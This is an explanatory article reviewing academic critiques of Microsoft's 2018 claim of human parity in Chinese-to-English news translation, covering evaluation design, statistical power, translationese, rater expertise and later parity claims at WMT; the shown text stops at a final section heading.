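# Academic Critiques of Machine Translation Human-Parity Claims after 2018

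## What did Microsoft claim in 2018, and how did it measure parity?

In March 2018, Hassan, Aue and colleagues reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that a Microsoft system had reached "human parity", meaning that its English translations of Chinese news sentences scored as well as those of professional translators. Two groups of academics re-ran the comparison that year and found the human translations better. The dispute matters outside linguistics too, because people who forecast AI progress often ask when machines will translate as well as humans do.

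Microsoft used the 2017 Chinese-to-English news test set from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which contains 2,001 sentences. Each year the WMT organisers publish texts, universities and companies submit their systems' translations, and the organisers score these with software and human judges. In 2018 WMT ran 14 translation tasks between English and seven other languages, according to *Findings of the 2018 conference on machine translation WMT18* (2018).

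### Why software could not settle the question

The most common automatic score, BLEU, measures how many words and short phrases a machine translation shares with a reference, a human translation used for comparison. The score is useful when systems are poor. But two good translators often word the same sentence differently, so a low overlap with the reference may only reflect different wording. Hassan and colleagues called reference-based scoring "nearly useless" for human or near-human translation.

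Microsoft's reported BLEU scores depended on which reference translation was used. One reference was a post-edited translation, made by people correcting Google Translate's output. Against it, Google Translate scored 46.97 BLEU and Microsoft's system 29.90. Against a translation that people had written from scratch, Google Translate scored 17.70 and Microsoft's system 20.70. Human judges gave Google's output the lowest average score of the nine translations they saw.

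Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) explain in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* that human judges usually assess a translation's adequacy and fluency. Adequacy is how fully and accurately the translation conveys the source's meaning, and judging it normally takes someone who reads both languages. Fluency is how well the translation reads in the target language, which a judge can assess without seeing the source.

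Judges also record their judgements in two common ways. In pairwise ranking, the judge sees two translations together and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. In direct assessment, the judge sees one translation at a time and rates it from 0 to 100. Judges agree more when they rank than when they use a five-point scale, but a ranking doesn't show how large the difference is. WMT used ranking for years and then moved to direct assessment, partly because agreement between its judges was low (Graham, Haddow and Koehn, 2020, *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*).

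### Two definitions and a procedure

Hassan and colleagues first defined parity intuitively, as a bilingual person judging a human translation and a machine translation to be of equivalent quality. They then extended this from one sentence to a whole test set and adopted a statistical definition, under which a machine has reached parity if there is "no statistically significant difference" between the quality scores people give its translations and those they give the human translations. This definition requires only that a test fail to tell the translations apart, rather than a positive judgement that they are equal.

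Microsoft's system, COMBO-6, combined nine neural models. Each model proposed eight translations of a sentence, and another program chose among them using features such as a language model's score for how natural the English was. Like other leading systems of the time, COMBO-6 translated each sentence without using the rest of the article.

To score the translations, Microsoft hired bilingual crowd workers, 15 for each round of evaluation. Each worker saw a Chinese sentence and one English candidate, without the surrounding article, and moved a slider between 0 ("not at all") and 100 ("perfectly") to show how accurately the English conveyed the meaning of the Chinese. The ratings therefore measured adequacy, and nobody rated fluency separately. Sentences appeared in random order, as was usual. Microsoft included deliberately damaged translations and discarded the ratings of workers who failed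 to notice them.

Some people score more generously on a slider than others, so the researchers standardised the scores. They converted each score x to z = (x − m)/s, where m and s were the mean and standard deviation of that worker's scores. They averaged these z-scores for each system and compared systems with a rank test. The test sorts two systems' scores into a single list and estimates the probability that a separation at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance if there were no real difference. If that probability was 0.05 or less, the researchers put the two systems in different clusters. They treated systems in the same cluster as tied.

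Microsoft's evaluation mostly followed WMT's method, with three changes. Workers compared each candidate with the Chinese source, whereas WMT's judges had used a reference translation, so a poor reference could not distort the scores. Workers rated all nine translations of every sentence, and three workers rated each item. Christian Federmann, who helped organise WMT and worked on this evaluation, did not help build the system, and the developers had no access to the new human translations.

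### The scores

Microsoft commissioned its main human benchmark from a translation vendor and told the vendor to translate from scratch, without online translation engines. It is called the first human translation here because critics later commissioned a second. The headline results follow.

| Translation | Average score (0–100) | Average z | Cluster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMBO-6 (the Microsoft system) | 69.0 | 0.237 | 1 |
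| First human translation | 68.5 | 0.220 | 1 |
| COMBO-5 (a variant) | 68.9 | 0.216 | 1 |
| COMBO-4 (a variant) | 68.6 | 0.211 | 1 |
| Post-edited Google Translate | 67.3 | 0.141 | 2 |
| Sogou (best system at WMT 2017) | 62.3 | −0.094 | 3 |
| Original WMT reference | 62.1 | −0.115 | 3 |
| Microsoft Translator, October 2017 | 56.0 | −0.398 | 4 |
| Google Translate, October 2017 | 54.1 | −0.468 | 4 |

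The Microsoft system and the first human translation were half a point apart and in the same cluster, which met the statistical definition of parity. The system scored at least 13 points above the products then on the market, and the later dispute did not depend on whether it was a real advance.

The team also tested whether the result was repeatable. It ran the evaluation three times on one subset of sentences and once on each of three other subsets. In all six rounds, the system and the first human translation ended in the same cluster. Nearly the same workers took part in the three runs on the same subset, so those runs mostly show that the workers were consistent.

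On each of the other three subsets, the first human translation scored higher than COMBO-6, by 0.7, 2.1 and 1.4 points. This is suggestive at most, because the human translation would lead on all three about one time in eight if the two were equally good. The headline figures pool only the three rounds on the repeated subset, the one subset on which COMBO-6 had the higher average. Hassan and colleagues chose not to pool across subsets because doing so might have distorted the standardised scores. That is a reasonable concern, but keeping the subsets separate left the rounds least favourable to the system out of the main table.

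### The claim about non-professional translators

The paper's abstract also claims that the system "significantly exceeds the quality of crowd-sourced non-professional translations", which matters for forecasts that use an amateur translator as the threshold. The evidence is a comparison with the original WMT reference, which scored 6.9 points below the system and ranked two clusters lower. The Microsoft team had noticed that vendors sometimes pass work to crowd workers, some of whom use online translation engines or barely know one of the languages. In the paper's own figures, Google Translate's output overlaps with the WMT reference more than Microsoft's much better-rated output does (33.56 BLEU against 28.07), which is consistent with an online engine having been used for the reference.

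Still, the label is doubtful. WMT's *Shared Task* (2017), the page that announced the news task, and Microsoft's press announcement (2018) both describe the translations as professional. WMT built the set from equal samples of newspaper text in each language, translating each sample into the other. For about half of the sentences, the English "reference" was therefore the original journalism and the Chinese "source" was a translation of it. The comparison shows that the system outscored a flawed reference, but it is poor evidence about amateur translators, since nobody recruited and tested any.

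### What the team did and did not claim

Hassan and colleagues limited their claim of parity to news translated from Chinese into English, judged against one set of human translations. They wrote that the result might not extend to other subjects or language pairs, especially those with little training data. Parity did not mean that the system was better than people or free of errors. When they checked 500 of COMBO-6's sentences by hand, they found incorrect words in 7.64%, grammatical faults in 6.33% and missing words in 5.46%.

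The press announcement repeated some of these cautions. Ming Zhou of Microsoft Research Asia said the system had yet to be tested on real-time news stories, and Arul Menezes, who helped to lead the project, described the conditions as the "best-case situation" for data. Yet Microsoft opened the announcement by saying its researchers believed the system could translate news sentences "with the same quality and accuracy as a person", a claim of equality that the experiment could not support.

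The team also released the translations and every individual rating, with anonymous identifiers for the workers. Läubli and colleagues praised the release, and much of the later criticism depended on this data.

### Why a tie is not evidence of equality

A test can fail to find a significant difference because any difference is negligible or because there is too little data to detect one. The statistical definition of parity does not distinguish between these cases. In a footnote, Läubli and colleagues warned that the word "parity" may lead readers to expect evidence of equivalence, when the definition requires only the absence of a significant difference.

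In Microsoft's tables, whether the post-edited translation reached parity depended on the number of ratings. In each of the three rounds on the repeated subset, with at least 609 ratings per system, it shared the top cluster with the first human translation and so met the statistical definition of parity. When the team pooled the three rounds, giving at least 1,827 ratings per system, it scored significantly below the first human translation. The sentences and translations were the same throughout, and the gap between the two scores was 0.057, 0.079 and 0.099 in the separate rounds and 0.079 in the pooled data.

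(The paper's text disagrees with its table on the first of these rounds. According to the text, Microsoft's systems outperformed the post-edited translation; the table puts them all in one cluster. Text and table agree on the other two rounds, which are enough to make the point.)

Uncertainty about an average shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings. As a rough guide, if the ratings were independent with a standard deviation of 1, two averages of 609 ratings each would have to differ by about 0.11 to be significantly different at the 0.05 level. With 1,827 ratings each, the threshold drops to about 0.065, so a gap of 0.079 would be significant only with the larger number of ratings.

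So whether a team finds parity depends partly on how many ratings it can afford. With twenty ratings per system, it would find parity almost everywhere, but with enough ratings it could probably find a significant difference between two competent human translators. Microsoft did not decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter. To argue for equivalence, researchers would have to set that margin and then show that the plausible range for the true difference lies inside it.

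The experiment also tested far fewer sentences than its number of ratings suggests. Graham and colleagues found in the released data that the 1,827 ratings per system included quality-control items and many repeat ratings of the same translations. The main comparison covered only 181 distinct sentences. Repeat ratings reduce the noise from individual judges, but they add no information about how the system would do on other sentences. Likewise, the evidence that the post-edited translation was worse is stronger for those 181 sentences than for news in general.

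Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect a real effect. Card, Henderson and colleagues concluded in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) that the most typical design for human rating studies has too little power to detect small differences between models. Graham and colleagues calculated the power of the rank test used in translation. Suppose a translation from one system has a 47% chance of scoring below a translation from the other, where 50% would mean no difference. The test would detect that difference only about 27% of the time with 330 distinct sentences, nearly twice the number in Microsoft's headline comparison, and about 81% of the time with 1,485.

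In *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022) analysed two years of Microsoft's internal evaluations, which typically had about 600 ratings per system, close to the size of a single round in 2018. For Chinese into English, those evaluations reliably detected only differences larger than 2.6 points. The first human translation's leads on the three other subsets were smaller, at 0.7 to 2.1 points.

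## What happened when academics re-ran the comparison?

Two groups re-ran Microsoft's comparison in 2018, both using the translations Microsoft had released. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk asked whether judges had missed errors because they never saw whole articles. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, also questioned the choice of texts and the expertise of the judges. Some of the two groups' results are much firmer than others.

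### Sentences and whole articles

Läubli and colleagues had professional translators compare the first human translation with COMBO-6's output by pairwise ranking, with ties allowed. Four translators judged adequacy against the Chinese text, while others judged fluency from the English alone. Each group judged both whole articles and isolated sentences in random order, which gives a two-by-two design.

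The translators who served as raters had an average of 13.7 years of experience. To check that they were paying attention, the researchers scrambled the words of one translation in some pairs, and the raters missed only 6 of 168 such items. The researchers used only texts from articles first written in Chinese. The other articles in the test set were first written in English, and the researchers thought a comparison on those would be hard to interpret.

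| Criterion | Unit | Human better | Tie | Machine better | Human share of untied ratings | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adequacy | Sentence | 86 | 19 | 103 | 45.5% | .244 |
| Adequacy | Article | 104 | 22 | 74 | 58.4% | < .05 |
| Fluency | Sentence | 106 | 36 | 66 | 61.6% | < .01 |
| Fluency | Article | 99 | 57 | 44 | 69.2% | < .001 |

The p-values come from a sign test, which leaves out ties and treats each remaining rating as a coin toss. For adequacy in isolated sentences, there were 189 untied ratings. If raters had no preference, the human translation would win 94.5 of these on average, with a standard deviation of √189/2 ≈ 6.87. It won 86, which is 8.5 fewer than expected, or 8 after the usual half-point correction for whole-number counts. That gap is 8/6.87 ≈ 1.16 standard deviations, and chance would produce one at least that large, in either direction, about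 24% of the time.

The human translation won 104 of the 178 untied ratings of whole articles. If raters had no preference, the expected number would be 89, with a standard deviation of 6.67. After a continuity correction, the gap is 14.5/6.67 ≈ 2.17 standard deviations, for a p-value of about 0.03.

One significant result and one non-significant result do not establish that the two differ. Läubli and colleagues reported no direct test of the difference, so the writer calculated the figures in this paragraph and the next two from their counts. The human share for adequacy was 12.9 percentage points higher for articles than for sentences. The pooled share is 190/367 ≈ 0.518, which gives a standard error of √(0.518 × 0.482 × (1/189 + 1/178)) ≈ 0.052. The difference is therefore about 2.48 standard errors (p ≈ 0.013).

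That calculation assumes independent ratings, but these were not. Four translators rated the same 50 articles, and the sentence total comes from only two of them, who both rated the same 104 sentences. Läubli and colleagues dropped the sentence ratings of the other two, who had judged articles containing some of the same sentences. For the two translators included in both totals, the human share rises from 45.5% to 57.6%, and p is about 0.06.

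The adequacy result for articles is fragile too. If each article counts once, by majority vote, the human translation wins 25 articles and the machine wins 16, with 9 ties (sign test, p ≈ 0.21). By the same count, the human translation wins 33 to 12 on fluency (p ≈ 0.003).

The experiment's firmest result is that professionals thought the human translation was better English, even when they saw one sentence at a time. Microsoft had not measured fluency. The evidence that context changed the adequacy verdict is suggestive, but weaker than the paper's emphasis on it implies.

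The fluency result surprised Läubli and colleagues, since earlier work had found fluency to be the main strength of neural systems. They suggest that the machine's more literal English may have bothered the adequacy raters less, because most of them were native Chinese speakers.

### An app with three names

There is good reason to expect context to matter. Läubli and colleagues looked at articles where ratings of individual sentences were mixed but raters strongly preferred the human translation of the whole article. One was a six-sentence story about 微信挪车, a service from the Xi'an traffic police for people whose cars are blocked by a vehicle with no driver in sight. Läubli (2022) reproduces the human translation in lecture slides.

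The human translator called the service "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while COMBO-6 called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". COMBO-6 translated every sentence separately, so it had no way to keep the name consistent. A careful bilingual judge might object to "Twitter" in a single sentence, but would have to see several sentences together to notice that the name keeps changing.

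Läubli and colleagues point out that, because of the same limitation, the result for whole articles may not carry over to systems that use context. Marcin Junczys-Dowmunt, a member of Microsoft's team, soon built such systems. *Microsoft Translator at WMT 2019* (Junczys-Dowmunt, 2019) described English-to-German models that read up to 1,000 word fragments at once, often a whole article. In preliminary human ratings, his document-level system averaged 92.6 out of 100 and a comparable sentence-level system averaged 86.6. He thought the added context probably caused the difference but wanted further tests to confirm it.

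### Chinese that began as English

WMT had translated about half of the Chinese test set from English, so Microsoft's system and the vendor's human translators both translated that half back into English.

Toral and colleagues expected Chinese source text that had been translated from English to favour the machine. Translated text, often called translationese, tends to be simpler, more explicit and more conventional than originally written text. The human translator has already resolved some of the ambiguities, so a system translating the text back into English has fewer chances to make mistakes.

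To check whether the translated half was simpler, the researchers divided the number of distinct words by the total number of words in a sample from each half. Both samples had about 22,270 words, because this ratio falls as a text gets longer. Lexical variety was 13% higher in the original Chinese (0.193) than in the translated half (0.171). This evidence is indirect, since the two halves also cover different news.

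They then recruited two professional translators and three bilingual researchers in language technology as raters. The raters worked through 49 articles in order, with the neighbouring Chinese sentences on screen, and ranked three translations of each sentence: the first human translation, the Microsoft system's and Google Translate's. This produced 6,675 pairwise judgements, about a third of which compared the human translation directly with Microsoft's.

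The researchers turned the judgements into scores with TrueSkill, a method that treats each comparison as a match between two players. Only the differences between scores are meaningful.

| Articles | First human translation | Microsoft system | Google Translate | Human–Microsoft difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written in Chinese (41 articles, 299 sentences) | 1.939 | 1.199 | −3.144 | Significant |
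| Translated from English (8 articles, 204 sentences) | 0.772 | 1.059 | −1.832 | Not significant |
| All 49 | 1.587 | 1.231 | −2.819 | Significant |

The human translation led clearly on original Chinese but had no lead on translationese. The translationese result rests on only eight articles, but Toral and colleagues found the same pattern in Microsoft's own data. They fitted a regression to all of Microsoft's released ratings, allowing for sentence length and for differences between sentences and between workers. On original Chinese, the human translation scored about 5 points higher than the Microsoft system on the 100-point scale (p = 0.06 in the model of all the ratings, p < 0.05 in a model of the original Chinese alone). On translationese, the machine scored slightly higher, but the difference was not significant.

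In a simpler analysis, Graham and colleagues split the ratings behind Microsoft's headline table by whether the source text was original Chinese or translationese. The first human translation outscored COMBO-6 on original Chinese, with an average of 67.1 to 64.3, but trailed it on translationese, 70.0 to 73.8. The half-point gap that Microsoft reported as parity therefore averaged a human lead and a slightly larger machine lead. They add that the split leaves only 92 and 89 distinct sentences, too few for a firm conclusion from these ratings alone.

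Other systems also benefited from translationese. In *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019) compared human scores for the 30 Chinese-to-English systems at WMT in 2017 and 2018. Twenty-eight scored higher on translationese than on original Chinese, and the average difference across all 30 was 3.6 points.

### Were the human translations any good?

Toral and colleagues also had a native English speaker and a native Chinese speaker read the human translations. They found grammatical errors or mistranslated names in many of the WMT organisers' Chinese sentences, and errors in word order, tense or prepositions in many of the vendor's English sentences.

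One English headline about an industrial loft getting a cosy makeover was translated into Chinese and then back into English. Microsoft's human translation, "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA", omitted the loft. COMBO-6 produced "DTLA's open-plan factory loft has undergone a comfortable makeover", and both professional raters preferred it.

Toral and colleagues speculated that an inexperienced translator had produced the human translations, or that someone had lightly corrected machine output, although Microsoft had told its vendor to translate from scratch. They published examples but no error counts, so this remains a suspicion. The examples also come from the half of the test set that was originally written in English, where the translators were working from flawed Chinese translations.

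Weak human translations could also explain why humans had no lead on translationese, and Microsoft's ratings are compatible with this. The Microsoft system scored over 6 points higher on translationese than on original Chinese, and Google Translate over 10 points higher, but the human translation scored only slightly higher. This could be because easy text helps machines more than people, or because the human translations of the translationese half were worse. If the human translations of the original Chinese were also weak, the Microsoft system would have lost to good ones by more.

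### Professional and non-professional judges

On text originally written in Chinese, the two professional translators gave the human translation a score of 2.247 and the Microsoft system 1.197, a significant difference. The three non-professionals gave them 1.324 and 0.940, a difference that was not significant. Toral and colleagues conclude that people without training in translation are more forgiving of a machine's errors.

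The professionals also agreed with each other more. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level that chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.254 for the professionals and 0.130 for the non-professionals on the first 18 articles, the cutoff used because one non-professional stopped there. Among the raters who finished all 49, kappa was 0.265 for the professionals and 0.196 for the non-professionals, a much smaller gap.

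The two professionals form only one pair, so their level of agreement could easily be unusual. Expertise is also confounded with native language, since one of the professionals was a native English speaker and all three non-professionals were native Chinese speakers. The direction of the result is plausible, but five people are too few to show how large the effect of expertise is.

Professional experience does not guarantee agreement either. Kappa among the professionals whom Läubli and colleagues recruited ranged from 0.13 to 0.32. When judging the adequacy of whole articles, two raters chose the same label 49% of the time, compared with about 42% expected by chance. They disagreed partly because the researchers had not defined how much better a translation had to be to be preferred over the other. One rater declared no ties in 50 articles, and another declared 15.

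### Which change broke the tie?

Both groups changed several features of Microsoft's evaluation at once, so neither can say with confidence which change mattered most. The most informative case is Läubli and colleagues' test of isolated sentences. Professional raters compared the two translations of original Chinese texts side by side and showed no significant preference on adequacy, so expert raters and original texts were not enough by themselves to produce one.

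That result depends on only two raters, however. One preferred the machine by 59 sentences to 42, and the other split evenly, 44 to 44. Even if their ratings were independent, the share of preferences for the human translation could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 53%, so a small human lead is possible. The crowd workers in Microsoft's evaluation also saw isolated sentences, and they favoured the human translation when Toral and colleagues separately analysed the ratings for text originally written in Chinese. Toral and colleagues cannot isolate the effect of context either, because all of their own raters saw the sentences in context.

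Graham and colleagues thought that both groups had used too few judges, that the judges had agreed too little, and that the ranking method was outdated. They also objected that neither group had calculated statistical power. With 55 items, the number of articles that Läubli and colleagues sampled, the rank test used at WMT would detect a small difference only about 8% of the time. But low power mainly produces false ties, so this objection is stronger against the tie on isolated sentences than against the human leads both groups found.

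Graham and colleagues then ran the comparison a third time, returning to crowd workers and the 0–100 scale. They used only text originally written in Chinese, kept the sentences in order within each article and covered far more sentences, about 900 for the human translation and 860 for COMBO-6. The human translation averaged 80.3 and COMBO-6 76.5, a significant difference. When the same workers rated whole articles, the averages were 78.9 and 76.0. This difference was not significant, which they attributed to having only about 110 articles per translation.

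Crowd workers could tell the human and machine translations apart when given original texts, surrounding context and enough sentences. Three teams using different judges and methods have found the first human translation better than COMBO-6 on news written in Chinese. This result is considerably better supported than any one explanation of why Microsoft's evaluation missed the difference. It applies only to one system, one kind of text and one language direction, a restriction that Toral and colleagues acknowledged for their own work.

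### Microsoft's response

Läubli told Slator, a trade publication for the language industry, that Microsoft's team had followed standard practice but that the practice needed to change. He also called the title of the team's paper "a bit bold".

Microsoft's team does not appear to have published a formal reply, though Toral and colleagues thanked Hany Hassan, the paper's lead author, for his comments on their critique. The nearest thing to a concession came from Christian Federmann, who had worked on Microsoft's evaluation. Graham, Federmann and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Assessing Human-Parity in Machine Translation on the Segment Level* that conclusions of human parity had been "still overly ambitious at that time". They also faulted the two 2018 critiques for dated rating methods, non-standard significance tests and a failure to plan for statistical power.

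## Which human translation should count, and how should parity be tested?

All three teams that found a human lead over Microsoft's system had used the same human translation, which Microsoft had bought. Members of the two groups of critics then worked with two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and commissioned another. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) reports their findings and proposes five rules for testing parity claims.

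### A second human translation

The second human translation came from a different vendor and covered only the articles first written in Chinese. The order included a check by a native English speaker, and the researchers describe the resulting fluency edits as aggressive. Four professional translators per criterion then compared translations in pairs, as in the 2018 experiment on whole articles. The table gives the share of ratings each side won, and the rest were ties.

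| Comparison | Unit | Adequacy | Fluency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second human v. Microsoft system | Sentence | 46.6% v. 34.6% | 58.2% v. 20.7% |
| Second human v. Microsoft system | Article | 50.0% v. 41.0% | 61.0% v. 18.0% |
| First human v. second human | Sentence | 56.7% v. 32.7% | 40.4% v. 35.6% |
| First human v. second human | Article | 64.0% v. 27.0% | 34.0% v. 44.0% |

When the professionals judged the adequacy of whole articles, they preferred the first human translation to the second by 64% to 27%, although both came from vendors selling professional work. The first translation's lead over the machine was narrower, at 52% to 37%.

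Läubli and colleagues report that the second translation beat the machine on fluency but was level with it on adequacy. The article ratings support the adequacy finding, since a lead of 100 to 82 could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.21), but the sentence ratings do not. The published percentages correspond to 194 ratings for the human translation, 144 for the machine and 78 ties. If raters had no preference, each side would win 169 of the 338 untied ratings on average, with a standard deviation of √338/2 ≈ 9.19. After the continuity correction, the human total is 24.5/9.19 ≈ 2.67 standard deviations above that average (p ≈ 0.008).

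Two translators rated each sentence, so the ratings are not independent. Even if the two ratings had matched for every sentence, which would halve the effective sample, p would be about 0.06. Unless the table contains an error, the professionals probably found the second human translation more adequate than the machine's, at least when rating sentences one at a time.

Results with the second human translation complicate the case for judging whole articles. Excluding ties, raters preferred the first human translation for adequacy in 45.5% of sentence ratings and 58.4% of article ratings. For the second, the figures were 57% and 55%, so the effect of context did not recur.

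The sentence-level results also form a cycle. Raters preferred the first human translation to the second, the second to the machine, and the machine to the first. The last preference was small and non-significant, depends on only two raters, and may be noise. Still, treating any one of these comparisons as a measurement of quality would be rash.

### Counting the errors

A co-author, a native speaker of both Chinese and English, also marked the errors in 150 sentences from each translation without being told which was which. The first human translation had errors in 81 sentences, the second in 103, and the machine translation in 118.

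The second translation's main weakness was omission. It left out words that mattered to the meaning in 62 sentences, compared with 22 for the first human translation and 34 for the machine. For example, a sentence about meetings between Apple and the retailer Suning didn't say that the meetings were recent. The second translation resembled the first on most other kinds of error. Each human translation had incorrect words in about a third of its sentences (51 and 52), while the machine had them in 85. The machine also put words in the wrong order in 17 sentences, compared with 1 and 4 for the humans.

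These counts depend heavily on who does the counting. Microsoft's team found incorrect words in 7.64% of the sentences it checked from the same system, while the co-author found them in 57%, using a classification based on Microsoft's. The two samples differed, but hardly enough to explain a sevenfold gap. The counts are therefore useful mainly for comparing translations marked by the same person, and here that person belonged to a team already arguing against parity. Hiding which translations are human and which are machine helps reduce bias, although the marker may still recognize a machine's style.

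By the co-author's standard, the better of the two professional translations still had an error in more than half of its sentences.

### The five rules

Läubli and colleagues drew the following rules from their experiments. They acknowledge that using professional raters and whole documents is expensive, and invite other researchers to find cheaper methods. The other drawbacks result from how people produce and evaluate translations.

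| Rule | Reason | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use professional translators as raters | Other raters overlook subtle errors | Higher fees, and usually fewer raters |
| Evaluate documents, not sentences | Raters cannot notice an inconsistent name or pronoun in a single sentence | More reading for each rating, and far fewer ratings |
| Evaluate fluency as well as adequacy | The human lead is most consistent in fluency | A second set of ratings, which may conflict with the first |
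| Do not heavily edit the human translation for fluency | Editors may remove part of the meaning | A benchmark that departs from the usual practice of revising for fluency |
| Use original source texts | Translated text is simpler and favours machines | A separate test set for each direction of translation |

The rule on fluency has the most consistent support in these experiments, because raters preferred the human translation to the machine's in every comparison, for both sentences and articles. The rule on editing has the least support. Nobody rated the second translation before it was edited, so either the translator or the editor could have caused the omissions. The edited version also wasn't significantly more fluent than the first translation.

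### A reversal in Czech

Another parity claim in 2018, besides Microsoft's, was based on results from WMT, where a system from Charles University in Prague scored significantly higher than a professional agency's translation of English news into Czech. The WMT organisers cautioned against treating the result as evidence of parity, partly because their judges had seen sentences in isolation.

In 2019 WMT used only original source texts and gave judges access to context. The same Czech system then scored 86.9, significantly below the human translation's 91.2. On the standardised scale, the human lead grew with context, from 0.11–0.22 for sentences without context to 0.24 for sentences shown in order and 0.39 for whole documents. Läubli and colleagues cite the reversal as support for their rules.

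The system's developers, Popel, Tomkova and colleagues, point out in *Transforming machine translation* (2020) that the 2018 and 2019 evaluations used different texts, and that in 2019 the translation company was newly instructed not to add or remove information. Additions and omissions had been a major weakness of the 2018 human translation. Better human translation may therefore explain some of the reversal, so its size cannot be credited to the new evaluation method alone.

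Popel and colleagues also re-tested the 2018 translations. They used articles first written in English, showed raters the surrounding text, and recruited six professional translators and a group of non-professionals. The professionals rated the machine's sentence higher for adequacy 49% of the time and the human's 33%. They rated the human's higher more often for fluency (64% to 23%) and overall quality (56% to 32%).

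This test followed at least four of the five rules, yet the machine did better than the human translation on adequacy. It is the best evidence against assuming that a careful evaluation will always restore the human lead. The developers were testing their own system, but they also reported that it did worse on the other two measures.

They also tested more directly whether people could tell machine translation from human translation. Fifteen participants each saw 100 separate sentences, half of them translated by the machine, and guessed the origin of each. Nine participants, including three professional translators, did not do significantly better than chance. But the lowest score was 56%, so those nine together must have guessed at least 504 of 900 correctly, when chance would give about 450. If the guesses were independent, that is at least 3.6 standard deviations above chance, which is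 good evidence that the nine as a group could tell the difference.

### Three more claims

WMT's 2019 results included three new claims, all about a Facebook system that appeared to match human translators from English into Russian and from German into English, and to beat them from English into German. WMT had dealt with the problem of translated source texts, but its judges were still crowd workers and machine translation researchers.

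In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, Toral (2020) re-tested all three. He had eight translators and six other people with advanced knowledge of the source language compare translations of 20 articles in each direction. They could see the neighbouring sentences and open the whole source article in a separate file. The translators' preferences were as follows:

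| Direction | WMT 2019 result | Human v. machine, translators only | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English to Russian | Parity | 42.3% v. 34.4% (p < 0.01) | Human better |
| English to German | Machine better | 36.9% v. 34.9% (p = 0.6) | Parity |
| German to English, preferred human translation | Parity | 46% v. 34% and 57% v. 35% (p < 0.001) | Human better |
| German to English, other human translation | Not tested | 39% v. 40% and 42% v. 46% (p = 0.4) | Parity |

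(The German-to-English rows give each of the two translators separately, and the p-values combine them.)

The German-to-English case shows most clearly that the choice of human translation can determine whether a system is judged to have reached parity. WMT used one of its two human translations as the reference and entered the other in the competition, where judges compared each entry with the reference instead of the German source. The translators in Toral's experiment strongly preferred the entered translation to the reference.

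The Facebook system's English was also closer in wording to the reference (BLEU 35.9) than the competing human translation was (21.9). The better translator probably lost points for differing from the worse one, who produced the reference. Toral concludes that this bias contributed to the finding of parity.

From English into German, the results did not support the claim that the machine was better, but they did not rule out parity. One translator tended to prefer the human translation and the other the machine's. Of the untied ratings, 51.4% favoured the human translation, and if the ratings were independent, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 56%. Toral suggests that the human translation may not have been as good as it could have been.

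### When experts mark every error

In a larger study, *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark every error in translations from WMT 2020, up to five per segment (usually a sentence). The translators could see the whole document. A minor error normally carried a penalty of 1 point and a major one 5, while a segment too garbled to analyse received 25. Three translators marked each segment, and the researchers averaged their penalties, so lower scores are better.

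From English into German, the two ordinary human translations scored 0.75 and 0.91, and the best machine translation scored 2.02. From Chinese into English, the human translations scored 3.43 and 3.62, and the best machine translation scored 5.03. In both directions, the two human scores differed by less than a fifth of the gap between either of them and the best machine score. The choice of translator, which had mattered greatly in the earlier comparisons, did not change the result here.

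WMT's judges had ranked the same translations very differently from the professionals. In Chinese to English, crowd workers ranked the human translation last of nine entries. In English to German, WMT's judges ranked a third human version last of ten. Linguists had produced it by paraphrasing an existing translation as freely as they could, and the professionals ranked it above every machine. Freitag and colleagues think that inexperienced judges prefer literal translations because these are easier to check against the source.

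The study came from Google, which had no obvious interest in making machine translation look worse. It is stronger evidence for using professional judges than the small experiments of 2018, but it also changed the rating method, and its scores describe systems from 2020.

### Too few documents

Rating whole documents makes low statistical power more likely, because an article of 20 sentences yields one rating instead of 20. Graham and colleagues calculated how many articles the rank test would need to detect a gap about as large as the one between the first human translation and one of Microsoft's systems. It would need roughly 385 to detect the gap 80% of the time, the conventional target. The two WMT 2020 test sets that Freitag and colleagues used contained only 130 and 155 documents.

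A researcher who follows the document rule but uses too few articles therefore makes parity easier to claim. *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (Fischer and Läubli, 2020), co-written by one of the critics, shows how a small sample can produce a tie. Ten translators at an insurance company received documents that mixed human translations from German with output from a machine trained on the company's own material. The translators, who believed that everything came from a machine, corrected the text and flagged wrong terminology, omissions and typographical errors.

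Fischer and Läubli found no significant difference between human and machine translation in any type of error, in any of the three target languages. The translators had to correct significantly more machine segments than human ones in English and French, but not in Italian. In English, they found omissions in 5 of 150 machine segments and 1 of 150 human ones (p = 0.21). Fischer and Läubli call parity "a matter of definition" and say that a proper test would need a larger sample.

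Graham and colleagues recommend a compromise, which they used in their own re-run: judges rate single sentences but read them in order. WMT adopted this in 2019. Toral objects that WMT's judges saw only the current sentence, so they could forget earlier details and could not look ahead to make sense of an ambiguous headline. His own raters could look back and ahead, but the translators said they opened the full article somewhere between "never" and "rarely", apparently because the neighbouring text was enough for most sentences.

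Freitag and colleagues found that, for a fixed budget, it was better to rate three consecutive sentences from each of many documents than long stretches of a few. Even so, they estimated that closely reproducing their full ranking would take about 950 ratings per system for English to German and 3,700 for Chinese to English, which is expensive when the raters are professional translators.

None of the five rules specifies a sample size. Graham and colleagues address this in a checklist, asking researchers to plan for at least 80% power and to report how many distinct translations they tested. But the checklist relies on ordinary significance tests, and neither set of recommendations requires researchers to decide beforehand how small a difference must be to count as negligible.

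### Most readers are not translators

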